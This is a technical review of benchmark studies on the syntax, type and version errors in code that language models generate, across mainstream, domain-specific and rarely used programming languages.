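In the first fragment, the list has a single owner, and the second line transfers ownership from `names` to `guests`, so the program can no longer read the list through `names`. In the second fragment, `sort` requires a type whose values all have a definite order. Floating-point numbers don't qualify because they include "not a number", a value that is neither smaller nor larger than any other. Programmers used to Python or Java would expect both fragments to work.

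These special rules are not the main reason for Rust's high total. Without ownership and trait errors, Rust would still have about 10,000 errors, more than half of them type mismatches, compared with 6,706 errors in C++.

Java's special category is less informative because the 593 errors for a missing public class probably come from the test setup rather than a rule of Java. Excluding them raises the share of type mismatches in Java from 43% to 51%.

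### How the mix changes with difficulty, prompt and model

On harder problems, missing imports make up a smaller share of the errors and type mismatches a larger one. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that difficulty mainly increases errors in which several parts of a program must fit together, while simple omissions often become less frequent. The shares give a misleading picture here, because the number of errors per 1,000 programs rises from about 67 on the easiest problems to about 268 on the hardest. Dividing the counts by the number of programs at each level shows that all three main kinds become more frequent:

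| Category | Share of errors, easiest problems | Share of errors, hardest problems | Errors per 1,000 programs, easiest | Errors per 1,000 programs, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 38.9% | 25.7% | 26 | 69 |
| Mismatched types | 29.4% | 34.0% | 20 | 91 |
| Undeclared variable | 4.4% | 7.9% | 3 | 21 |

Missing imports nearly triple, type mismatches more than quadruple, and undeclared variables increase sevenfold. The errors that depend most on distant declarations increase fastest, which fits the researchers' idea that models fail to keep the parts of a program consistent with one another.

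Asking the models to reason step by step before writing code had a mixed effect. In C++, it cut the total number of errors from 6,706 to 5,909, and the share of those errors that were missing imports from 56.6% to 40.7%. Missing imports fell by about 1,400, while all other errors together rose by about 600. Calls to undeclared functions rose from 454 to about 740. Nogueira and colleagues report consistent results in the other three languages.

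The choice of model matters even more. In C++, missing imports made up 51% to 93% of the errors for six of the seven models. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, the newest, which omitted a needed import only once in 8,255 programs. Its most common error was a type mismatch, with 30 cases. The high share of missing imports in the C++ data therefore comes from the older or smaller models, and the problem may have disappeared from current ones. gpt-oss-120b may also have avoided the error by including GCC's catch-all header, `<bits/stdc++.h>`.

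Training a model specifically for code seems to reduce the number of errors without changing the mix of error types. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B made 970 errors in C++ and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486, but missing imports accounted for slightly more than half of each model's errors.

### Are syntax errors common?

Nogueira and colleagues removed the category for syntax errors, so they reported no figure for them. A missing bracket would now usually belong under "other". The experts put 25 of their 300 programs there, so even if all 25 had syntax errors, such errors would account for only about 8% of the sample.

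Older studies found a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues recorded 314 compile errors in C, C++ and Java, but 159 came from functions that ChatGPT had left empty and 44 from conflicts with LeetCode's own code. Of the remaining 111, 84 involved undeclared variables or functions and only 6 were syntax errors. Few errors came from missing headers because LeetCode adds most headers.

Wang and colleagues found that most of their 557 wrong Python solutions ran without compile errors, and concluded that the models had learned Python's syntax adequately. (The large "syntactic characteristics" branch of their taxonomy describes where in the code an error occurs, such as in a loop or an `if` statement, not whether it is a syntax error.) Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, gave GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B 2,268 problems in Python and Java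 and discarded only 27 programs that didn't compile. They called all 27 "syntactic mistakes", but their definition covers anything that stops compilation, so some of the Java programs may have had type errors instead.

One study seems to contradict this. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, asked 16 models to write C programs and found that "syntax error" was the largest category, with about a third of all errors. Several differences explain the result:

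- **The models were weaker.** They ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, and only 2.9% of the smallest model's programs compiled on the first attempt.
- **The category was broader.** The taxonomy has six categories, and none of them covers type mismatches or undeclared variables. "Syntax error" is the most natural place for both.
- **The tasks were a selection.** The researchers classified errors only on tasks where access to a compiler had helped many models. This probably favours errors that a compiler message makes easy to fix, including syntax errors.

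A third is therefore an upper estimate for grammar errors, and some of the models it covers are far too small for serious programming.

*An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024) reports many syntax errors in generated COBOL, a business language from 1959, and describes such errors as "extremely rare for other languages". *COBOLAssist* (2026) found that misuse of COBOL's program structures caused 35.1% of compile errors in generated code, compared with 19.8% in human-written code. The human figure comes from a 1974 study, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models struggle most with the overall program layout that COBOL requires and few modern languages share.

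### Code in the wrong language

The second-largest category in the study by Kjellberg and colleagues was code in another language when the prompt had asked for C. Most of it was Python, followed by C++. A C compiler reports syntax errors in a Python program even if the program is valid Python. The model has failed to follow the instruction, but the errors are not evidence of how well it knows C's grammar. Such programs are still failures for the user, but counting them with errors such as misplaced semicolons would greatly exaggerate the number of grammar errors.

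C++ is harder to separate from C because the two languages share so much. A program might be valid C except for the line `int &r = x;`, which declares a reference, a C++ feature that C lacks. One annotator might label this a syntax error, while another might label it as C++. Nogueira and colleagues have no wrong-language category, so any C++ in their C results would be spread across other labels, such as undeclared functions and headers that don't exist.

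Kjellberg and colleagues also kept separate categories for answers with no code and for answers in which explanatory text ran into the code. Neither kind of answer is a program that breaks C's rules. The same applies to the empty functions that made up half of Liu and colleagues' errors.

### What might cause the recurring errors

Most of the explanations for the counts above are untested. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that Rust's strictness and its scarcity in training data also explain its many type errors, but neither the error counts nor the failure rates can separate these two causes. One test would be to count the rejected Rust programs that would be valid if Rust converted number types as C does. If most would be, strictness would be the better explanation. Training otherwise identical models on different amounts of Rust would test the effect of scarcity.

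The researchers suggest that models differ in how often they omit imports because some may have been trained on more LeetCode solutions, which often lack `#include` lines. This is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it for commercial models because the training data are not public.

The order in which models write may also contribute to missing imports. Import lines come at the top of a file, so a model usually writes them before the code that needs them. In the example above, GPT-4.1-mini wrote its two `#include` lines before it wrote `uint32_t`, and ordinary generation gave it no way to go back. Two results fit this explanation. Step-by-step reasoning, which lets a model plan the program first, reduced missing imports in C++ by more than a third, and gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, made almost no such errors. But gpt-oss-120b is also newer and larger than most of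 the other models, and step-by-step prompts do more than make a model plan first. A more direct test would have a model write the body of each program first and the import lines last.

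## Tests in specialised and less common languages

Most of the benchmarks so far use languages that are very common in models' training data. Programmers also work in domain-specific languages, each built for one field, such as circuit design or database queries, and in general-purpose languages that are old, new or rare. Models break the rules of these languages more often, and in several of them they make basic grammar mistakes that have become rare in Python or C++. Rejection rates also depend heavily on the model. In the broadest study, which covers only openly available models, the language's own tools rejected about two programs in three. In Verilog, a language for hardware design, the tools rejected 2% to 3% of programs from the best closed models of early 2026.

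### Eighteen languages and two checks

For *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted 13,045 research papers into 18 fields and picked one language for each field. They gave seven models the same tasks in all 18 languages, at temperature zero and without worked examples. To pass the "syntax" check, a program had to be accepted by the language's parser, compiler or similar tool. To pass the "semantic" check, it also had to do the task, which the researchers tested, for example, by simulating a circuit or comparing query results.

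On average, 31.37% of programs passed the first check and 11.64% passed the second. The first figure is the closer one to conformance, although its depth varies. For Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, a compiler checks types as well as grammar, whereas for jq, which transforms data files, a parser checks only the grammar. The second figure measures functional correctness. Behavior Tree XML, which describes how a robot chooses its actions, shows how the two can differ. Suppose the task is to make sure that a door is open:

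```xml
<Sequence>
  <IsDoorOpen/>
  <OpenDoor/>
</Sequence>
```

A `Sequence` stops at the first step that fails, so this robot tries to open the door only if it is already open. The program should use `Fallback`, which moves on to the next step when one fails. Both versions are valid. Zhou and colleagues found that models often wrote trees that the robotics software accepted but had the wrong structure, and only 0.73% of the programs in this language completed their task.

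The next table gives semantic pass rates for ten of the languages.

| Language | Field | Tool for the first check | Mean of seven models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDScript | Video games | Godot | 47% | 67% |
| Verilog | Digital circuits | Icarus Verilog | 42% | 68% |
| Dafny | Program verification | Dafny | 22% | 43% |
| Structured Text | Factory control | RuSTy-compatible checker | 20% | 39% |
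| Verilog-A | Analog circuits | OpenVAF | 5% | 19% |
| Behavior Tree XML | Robotics | BehaviorTree.CPP | 0.7% | 4% |
| SysML v2 | Systems engineering | SysML v2 validator | 0.2% | 1% |
| Nextflow | Bioinformatics | Nextflow trial run | 0% | 0% |
| UFL | Physics equations | Python and UFL | 0% | 0% |
| OpenQASM 3 | Quantum circuits | OpenQASM parser | 0% | 0% |

The zeros have different causes. Nextflow programs often passed the first check but failed the second, while almost every UFL and OpenQASM 3 program failed the first. Zhou and colleagues trace the UFL failures to UFL's own set of functions. For instance, a model might write `gradient(u)` when the function is called `grad(u)`. In OpenQASM 3 and SysML v2, models also mixed in features from older versions.

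Verilog-A looks much like Verilog, and Zhou and colleagues use the term "syntactic deception" for languages whose familiar appearance hides different rules. This model of a resistor is an example of code that looks right:

```verilog
module resistor(p, n);
  inout p, n;
  electrical p, n;
  parameter real r = 1000.0;
  analog I(p, n) <+ V(p, n) * r;
endmodule
```

The current through a resistor is the voltage divided by the resistance, but the fifth line multiplies them. At one volt, the simulated resistor carries 1,000 amperes instead of 0.001. The code still conforms to Verilog-A. An `assign` statement copied from ordinary Verilog would not conform, because Verilog-A describes only analog behaviour and doesn't include `assign`.

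### Does the language matter more than the model?

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in pass rates is associated with the language and how much with the model. They described the pass rate of model *m* in language *d* as *μ* + *α<sub>d</sub>* + *β<sub>m</sub>* + *ε<sub>dm</sub>*, where *μ* is the overall mean, *α<sub>d</sub>* an adjustment for the language, *β<sub>m</sub>* an adjustment for the model and *ε<sub>dm</sub>* the remainder. Differences between languages accounted for 76.99% of the variation in semantic pass rates, and differences between models for 7.86%. The averages are consistent with this, ranging from 0% to 47% across languages but only from 5% to 18% across models. On the first check, which is more relevant to conformance, the language accounted for 64.53% of the variation and the model for 15.94%.

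These percentages describe the 18 languages and seven models in the study and would change with a different selection. Each language also had its own tasks and checker, so the "language" share includes the difficulty of the tasks, which can have a large effect. In *VHDLSuite* (Shen, Shao and colleagues, 2026), 3.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's Verilog programs failed to compile on a simpler set of problems, compared with 28.4% on a set with larger designs.

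The choice of models limits the result more. Zhou and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, because of the cost and because providers change them over time. Four of their seven models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The headline figures are macro-averages that count each of the 126 language-model pairs equally, so Qwen3-1.7B affects the mean as much as DeepSeek-v3.2, which is hundreds of times larger. The four small models averaged a semantic pass rate of about 8%, and the two largest, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7, about 18%. Macro-averaging also gives UFL's 25 tasks the same weight as thousands of tasks in other languages, but this matters less for the first check. Weighting by the number of tasks gives 33.13% for the first check and 8.10% for the second.

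### Four possible explanations

Why are some languages so much harder? Zhou and colleagues scored each language on four factors:

- **Knowledge demand:** how many specialist terms and local functions its programs use.
- **Syntax familiarity:** how closely it resembles common languages.
- **Harness complexity:** how much surrounding setup a program needs before it can run.
- **Release year:** a rough measure of how new and unstable the language is.

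Knowledge demand correlated most strongly with the semantic pass rate (−0.508). Languages that need more specialist knowledge tended to have lower pass rates, and this factor accounts for about a quarter of the variation between languages (0.508 squared). Syntax familiarity had little relationship with success. Harness complexity was more closely linked to the first check than to the second.

Eighteen languages are too few to support much more than this. The 95% interval for the main correlation runs from −0.770 to −0.006, or from a strong relationship to practically none. Its *p*-value of 0.030 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test, but a common correction for testing four factors lowers the threshold to 0.0125. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result fails this stricter test. Behavior Tree XML also fits the pattern poorly, since its pass rate is below 1% despite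 low knowledge demand and high familiarity.

They built a tool that uses the four factors to estimate pass rates for a new language. When they left out one language at a time and predicted its semantic pass rate from the others, the average error was 11.78 percentage points, slightly more than the mean pass rate. They recommend the tool only for a first guess about what might go wrong.

### Verilog and VHDL

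The closed models that DSL-Bench left out have been tested on Verilog. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models ten attempts at each of 156 problems, without compiler feedback. They recorded whether each program failed in parsing, later static checks or simulation.

| Model | Grammar errors | Static errors | Passed simulation |
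|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 76.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.2% | 3.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.3% | 0.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.5% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.4% | 6.5% | 11.9% |

The best and worst models differ much more here than in DSL-Bench, where Verilog pass rates ranged from 16% to 68%. If other languages showed a similar spread, a larger share of the variation would be associated with the model.

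Liu and colleagues give a typical static error, shown here in a slightly different layout:

```verilog
module dff(input clk, input d, output q);
  always @(posedge clk) q <= d;
endmodule
```

An output is a wire by default, and code inside an `always` block can't assign a value to a wire. Declaring the port as `output reg q` fixes the program. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) describes a related mistake, in which models declare a variable twice because it serves as both an output and a register. Liu and colleagues' static category mixes rule violations with code that the Verilog standard allows but engineers avoid, such as delays that a simulator can run but a chip can't implement.

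The testing procedure also affects these rates. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed 11.9% of the time here but 33.3% in DSL-Bench, which takes its 156 Verilog tasks from the same benchmark, VerilogEval. The two studies may have used different prompts or extracted code from answers differently. Similar differences could explain Gemini 3 Pro's many grammar errors, since a preview version of the model had the lowest compile failure rate of seven models in Shen and colleagues' VHDL tests. VHDL, the other main hardware language, has stricter rules than Verilog.

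The most common failure in VHDL was a signal without a proper initial value, and conflicting names were also frequent. Shen and colleagues describe a model that wrote a 16-bit adder out of smaller adders and put the largest component first. Verilog allows this order, but VHDL requires each component to come before any component that uses it, so GHDL, an open-source VHDL compiler, reported six errors. The model fixed them all by reversing the order, without changing the logic.

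### Structured Text and COBOL

Structured Text, defined by the international standard IEC 61131-3, is a language for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factory machines. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 tasks. They translated the answers into C with Matiec, an open-source compiler, and compiled the C with GCC. On the first attempt, 84.9% of programs passed both steps, ranging from 69.1% for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 96.7% for GPT-5.5. The rate fell from 91% on tasks with reference solutions of up to 20 lines to 73% on tasks with solutions longer than 80 lines.

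They also sorted 146 compile failures from five of the models by the compiler's first error message. Malformed statements, declarations and expressions made up 68% of them, and type errors 14%. The pattern is almost the reverse in C++ and Java, where type errors are common and grammar errors rare. Counting only the first message exaggerates the difference, because a compiler usually parses a program before checking its types and a grammar error can hide a type error.

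Even so, 74.6% of the programs in this study compiled and behaved correctly, compared with 20% in DSL-Bench for the same language. The two studies used different models, tasks and checkers, and DSL-Bench has only 31 tasks in Structured Text, so its low score is weak evidence about the language itself.

A capable model can do much worse in an old language such as COBOL. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) tested models on 146 short tasks with the GnuCOBOL compiler, and only 19.2% of gpt-oss-120b's programs compiled. In C++, about 99% of the same model's programs compiled, on contest problems that were probably harder. GPT-4o reached 41.8% in COBOL, but the paper did not test any recent frontier models.

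Besides the layout errors that make up the largest category in *COBOLAssist*, 17.2% of the compile errors in that study came from misuse of built-in functions. The first line below is invalid, and the second is correct:

```cobol
COMPUTE WS-REST = WS-N MOD 2
COMPUTE WS-REST = FUNCTION MOD(WS-N 2)
```

Several other languages put `MOD` between two numbers, as in the first line. Another 5.6% of the errors came from blocks without an ending such as `END-IF`. Some models also wrote a second `LINKAGE SECTION`, which lists the data that a program receives from its caller. The benchmark's prompt already contains this section, so the test format may have encouraged the mistake.

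Syntax is not the main difficulty in every specialised language. In Lean, which mathematicians use to write proofs that a computer can check, *MA-ProofBench* (2026) found that syntax errors were the least frequent kind. Most errors were unfinished proofs or references to library theorems that don't exist or that the program hadn't made available.

### Scarce data or a similar language?

The `MOD` error could have two causes. The model may have seen too little COBOL to know the right form, or it may have seen the right form but followed the convention of a better-known language. More examples should fix the first problem, but the second can persist even after a model has seen the rule.

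The best evidence on the effect of scarce training data comes from training the same model on more data. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's COBOL programs compiled in 10.3% of cases. After further training on COBOL programs and documentation, the rate rose to 73.8%, and the 14B version's rate rose from 12.3% to 74.0%. In Verilog, Liu and colleagues found grammar and static errors in 63.9% of programs from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and in 5.2% of those from a version that other researchers had trained for hardware design. Not all of these large gains come from knowing the language better, because the training also teaches a model how to answer the kind of question in the benchmark.

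Models do poorly in very new languages, of which they have seen almost no examples. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages with stable or public releases from 2024. The models solved 0% to 20% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. About two thirds of GPT-4o's failures were grammar errors, which implies that around 60% of all its programs in these languages were ungrammatical. In most better-known languages, grammar errors made up less than a tenth of failures.

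*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the two causes. It tested six models on Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. When the models received only the task, about 83% of their failures contained syntax from another language, such as Python's `if x > 0:`, where Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition. This alone doesn't prove interference, because a model that hasn't learned Cangjie will probably use syntax it has learned from other languages.

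The more informative evidence comes from changing the prompt. Cheng and colleagues added a short summary of Cangjie's syntax, a correct Python solution to the same task, or both. These are the percentages of GPT-5's programs that compiled, on 164 short tasks:

| | Without a Python solution | With a Python solution |
|---|---|---|
| Without the syntax summary | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| With the syntax summary | 67.1% | 45.1% |

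The summary is only 2,146 tokens long, so most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks came from missing knowledge that a few pages could supply. But once GPT-5 had the rules, also giving it a Python solution made it break them more often. 36 fewer of its programs compiled, even though the Python code contained the algorithm it needed. Four of the other five models also did worse, by 3 to 10 percentage points, while Qwen3-Coder did 4 points better.

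This is good evidence that a similar language can interfere when its code is in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about interference from training, which matters more when a programmer asks for COBOL without including code in another language. The VHDL adder has the same limitation, because Shen and colleagues were using a model to translate Verilog designs at that stage, and it may have copied the order from the Verilog. *HaVen* (2025) gives a clearer sign of interference from training, an example in which a model began a Verilog adder with `def adder_4bit()`, as in Python, although the prompt contained no Python.

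Similarity to a more common language can also help a model write correct code. In MoonBit, a function that calculates the volume of a cube can have the body `return l * l * l;`, which is also valid in Java and Rust, so a model can get it right without knowing MoonBit. Giagnorio and colleagues found that models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, although GitHub has nearly twice as many R projects. They suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python.

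## Probes of what models know about language rules and versions

Resemblance between languages can also cause errors that no compiler reports. The expression `x < y == y` is valid in both C and Python but means different things. C compares `x` with `y` and then compares the result, which is 0 or 1, with `y`. Python treats it as `x < y and y == y`. If `x` is 1 and `y` is 2, the result is false in C and true in Python. A benchmark that only compiles programs would miss this mistake. Researchers have therefore also used small tests, in which they either question a model about a single rule or give it a task for a stated version of a language or library.

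### Questions about languages and C editions

Derek Jones, who has built compilers and written a sentence-by-sentence analysis of the C standard, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Grok 4.6 in September 2026 on several expressions whose meaning differs between programming languages. He described the results in *LLM handling of programming language differences* (2026) on his blog, The Shape of Code. Both models noticed that `x < y == y` differs between C and Python and added the right parentheses. They did the same when converting `!x == y` from C to Fortran, which applies the "not" to the whole comparison rather than to `x` alone.

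Jones also asked what a C program prints when the answer depends on the edition of the standard. Shortened and with other names, the program calculates this value:

```c
#define SIZE(U) sizeof(U"s"[0])
int value = SIZE("")*2 //**/ 2
            ;
```

It then prints "C90" if the value is 1, "C99" if it is 2 and "C11" if it is 8. Two changes to C produce the three results:

| Edition | Meaning of `U"s"` | Meaning of `//**/ 2` | Value |
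|---|---|---|---|
| C90 | The argument `""` followed by `"s"` | Divide by 2 | 1 × 2 / 2 = 1 |
| C99 | The argument `""` followed by `"s"` | A comment | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| C11 | A string of 32-bit characters | A comment | 4 × 2 = 8 |

C90 has no `//` comments, so a C90 compiler reads a division sign, an empty comment (`/**/`) and the number 2. C99 introduced `//` comments, so a C99 compiler treats the division as part of a comment. In both editions, the compiler replaces the macro's parameter, `U`, with `""`, which joins the neighbouring string to form `"s"`, whose first character occupies one byte. C11 made `U"..."` a new kind of string, in which `U` is no longer a separate name that the macro can replace and each character occupies four bytes on ordinary machines.

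ChatGPT answered only for C11, and corrected itself after Jones pointed out how the line is parsed under C90. Grok answered only for the latest standard. When Jones asked about other possible outputs, it found them by running GCC with different `-std` options, so its second answer is not evidence of the model's own knowledge. The exact option matters, because `-std=gnu90` accepts `//` comments as an extension and the program prints "C99" in that mode.

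Jones concluded that both models handled all the differences he tried, though for the C editions this was true only after a follow-up question. A model can reasonably assume a recent edition when the user doesn't name one, but somebody who maintains C90 code could get a wrong answer without noticing. Jones also tested only two models with a handful of questions, and he doesn't report repeating any of them.

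### Writing invalid programs and detecting them

In October 2024, Jones had ChatGPT 4o write programs that break C's rules on purpose. Compiler developers need such programs to test their compilers. He gave the model the text of 31 of the standard's constraint clauses, leaving out the trivial ones, and asked for very short programs that test whether a compiler reports each violation. One constraint limits addition to numbers and certain pointers, so a suitable test would be:

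```c
struct point { int x, y; } a, b;
int main(void) { a + b; }
```

ChatGPT wrote 242 tests. The Shape of Code reports that Jones spotted no incorrect ones, although he compiled only some of them. The model left some requirements untested. For example, it wrote no tests for a sentence about pointer conversions when Jones submitted the full clause, but wrote reasonable ones when he submitted the sentence alone. No response contained more than ten tests, so a limit on response length may explain some of the omissions.

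A newer model did worse when it had to write a compiler that enforced such rules. In February 2026, Anthropic described a C compiler, written by Claude Opus 4.6 at a cost of more than $20,000, that could compile the Linux kernel. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (The Shape of Code, 2026), Jones tested it on rarely used features of C. It handled complex numbers, awkward scoping rules and oddities of the preprocessor, but failed to detect many constraint violations, including arithmetic on structures, as in the example above, and repeated declarations of the same name.

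Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, attributes this to the training data, because most public C code contains no such errors. This hypothesis may not be the whole explanation. Public code includes the GCC and Clang test suites, which contain many deliberately invalid programs, and ChatGPT 4o, an older model, could write invalid programs when asked.

The project's goals offer another explanation. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created Clang, reviewed the same compiler and was generally impressed. It quotes his conclusion that current AI systems are good at "optimizing toward measurable success criteria". A compiler can build Linux even if it never rejects an invalid program. If the project measured success mainly by compiling working software, adding the checks would have contributed little to that success. Anthropic hasn't released the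 prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether it did. Repeating the project with the added goal of rejecting a large set of invalid programs would test this explanation. If the model then wrote good checks, a lack of knowledge would be an unlikely cause of their absence in the original compiler.

### Language rules and library rules

Most tests of version knowledge concern libraries, and misusing a library doesn't always violate the language specification. It depends on who sets the rule:

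| What changed | Who sets the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The language | The language's designers | Lean 4 dropped the `begin ... end` proofs of Lean 3 |
| The standard library | Usually the same people | Python 3.12 removed the module `distutils` |
| A third-party library | The library's own developers | Seaborn, which draws charts, replaced the argument `bw` with two others |

The C standard includes C's standard library. Python documents its standard library separately from the language reference, but each Python version comes with its own. Ding and Stevens (2026) point out in *Stdlib or Third-Party?* that Python's standard library changes much less than third-party packages do. Python's language reference has no rules about the third-party package Seaborn, so a call with the old `bw` argument is still valid Python even if it fails.

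Old library versions can also be incompatible with newer versions of the language. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), models tend to choose library versions from before 2022. Many of these need `distutils` during installation, which makes them unsuitable for Python 3.12.

The difference between deprecated and removed features also matters. A deprecated feature still works, but its developers advise against using it and may remove it later. Code that uses a deprecated feature may produce a warning, while code that uses a removed feature fails.

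### Tests that name a version

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems that researchers spent more than 350 hours writing. They searched the change logs of 26 libraries for changes that break existing code, wrote a task that depends on each change, and named the required version in the prompt. They then ran each answer with that version installed. When asked for a chart with Seaborn 0.13.0, GPT-4o-mini used the deprecated argument `bw`, and the test rejected the program for that reason.

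The best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. The libraries date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen the right versions in training. The difficulty was choosing among the versions they had seen. But the benchmark has no matching problems about functions that never changed, so some failures may be ordinary programming mistakes.

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *LibEvoBench*. They recorded which functions existed in 29 versions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy) and which arguments each function took, then tested models on functions that had stayed the same and functions that had changed. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on changed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. So for strong models of 2026, library changes were associated with a loss of about six or seven points,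 far less than one might expect from GitChameleon's 50% failure rate.

Naming the version in the prompt did not improve the results. Adding a description of the intended function, without its name, raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues present this as a benefit of documentation, but the description also indicates which function the programmer wanted, so the gain is weak evidence that documentation prevents version errors.

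The requested version matters more in a test by Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*. They gave models 50 tasks for Qiskit, a Python library for quantum computing, and asked for three different versions. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed in the requested version:

| Model | Qiskit 0.43 (2023) | Qiskit 1.3 (2024) | Qiskit 2.0 (2025) |
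|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| Grok 4.20 | 59% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 4% | 13% |

Llama 3.3 scored low on the two newer versions, which is unsurprising because its training data ends in December 2023, before they came out. The other three models did worst on the middle version. When GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, 25% of the programs it wrote for version 1.3 passed in that version, but 69% of the same programs passed in version 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz infer that the model often wrote in the newest style, whatever version the prompt requested. Models can therefore err towards newer versions as well as older ones.

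The scoring probably exaggerates the dip. Version 1.3 warns about many features that version 2.0 removed, and a program that triggers a deprecation warning doesn't count as a pass, even if it works. When the stronger models failed, it was often for this reason.

### Features newer than the training data

A model can't have learned a feature that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Researchers can test how models handle unfamiliar features by inventing a change, which guarantees that no model has seen it. But *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) criticises one such benchmark as unrealistic, giving the example of a made-up `reverse` argument for a NumPy sorting function. Researchers can instead collect real changes from after the cutoff, as Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues did for a set of Rust tasks.

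Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RustEvo²*, used real changes from both before and after the cutoff. Their benchmark is closer to the language itself than the Python ones, because 380 of its 588 changes come from Rust's own standard library. A language model wrote a task for each change that required the new feature without naming it. These are the average success rates of five models from 2024:

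| | Changes before the cutoff | Changes after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the feature | 56% | 33% |
| Information in the prompt | 71% | 41% |

The gap grew from 24 to 30 percentage points when the prompt included the information. If missing knowledge were the only problem, most of the gap should have closed. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of information about features they already know. But the two columns contain different tasks, so the later tasks may be harder.

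A larger comparison tested ten models, all of which had the information. Their average success rate was 66% for newly added features, 58% for functions with changed arguments or return types, 40% for deprecated features, and 38% for functions that behaved differently but took the same arguments. The figure for deprecated features is based on only about 24 tasks.

Code that fails these tests may still be valid Rust, because the tests check that a program uses the required feature, and an older way of doing the same thing often still compiles. For example, instead of using a newly added method for taking the first few elements of a list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a longer version with `unsafe` code. The result worked, but it unnecessarily turned off some of Rust's safety checks.

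In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 270 real changes to Python libraries into the prompt, so the models only had to follow what they had just read. The 11 models were old or small, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini. With a short description of the change, 75% of programs made some use of the new feature and 43% of those ran, or about a third of all programs. With full documentation, 93% made some use of it and 66% of those ran, or about 62% of all programs. Among the programs that used the new feature but failed, wrong arguments were the most common cause.

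Older models also often used deprecated functions. Ashik and colleagues cite an earlier study that found rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. These rates are weak evidence about current models, and newer results are harder to get. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the training data of Anthropic's models now extends to June 2026, so a test that starts after the cutoff can draw on only a few months of changes.

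### Older versions in new code

The clearest violations of a language's own rules occur in languages that changed a great deal between versions, such as SysML, which engineers use to describe complex systems like vehicles. According to *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026), version 1 extended UML, a notation for software diagrams, while version 2 has a new foundation and a fully specified text form. Version 1 would call a type of vehicle a block, but version 2 defines it with `part def Vehicle;`. A language model that writes `block Vehicle;` is using a keyword that version 2 doesn't have.

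Zhou and colleagues found that, in DSL-Bench, models often wrote fragments in the style of UML or SysML v1. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) describes earlier work in which models made the same mistake and also used keywords that don't exist in SysML v2.

Models also mixed old and new forms in OpenQASM 3, a language for quantum circuits. Unlike Qiskit, OpenQASM is a language with its own specification, so these mistakes can violate it. Some old forms are harmless because version 3 still accepts them, such as declaring two quantum bits with `qreg q[2];` instead of the newer `qubit[2] q;`. Others now mean something different, such as `^`, which raises a number to a power in version 2 but is bitwise "exclusive or" in version 3.

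Zhou and colleagues give examples of these errors but didn't count them, so it is unclear how many OpenQASM 3 programs failed because of old syntax and how many because the models knew too little about either version.

Models also mix up versions of Lean. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) shows o3-mini using the Lean 3 keyword `begin` when asked for a Lean 4 proof. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because models have seen much more Lean 3 code than Lean 4 code. Some of these mistakes are easy to repair. The proof-writing system in *APOLLO* (2025) automatically replaces certain Lean 3 keywords before it compiles a proof.

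### Does a model that knows a rule follow it?

Models don't always apply the information they have. The best evidence comes from asking them to check their own work. After supplying full documentation, Ashik and colleagues told the models to reason step by step and then compare their code with the documentation. Among programs that used the new feature, the share that ran rose from 66% to about 74%, mostly because of the final check. The models received no new facts about the library, so in these cases they had the information they needed but hadn't applied it the first time.

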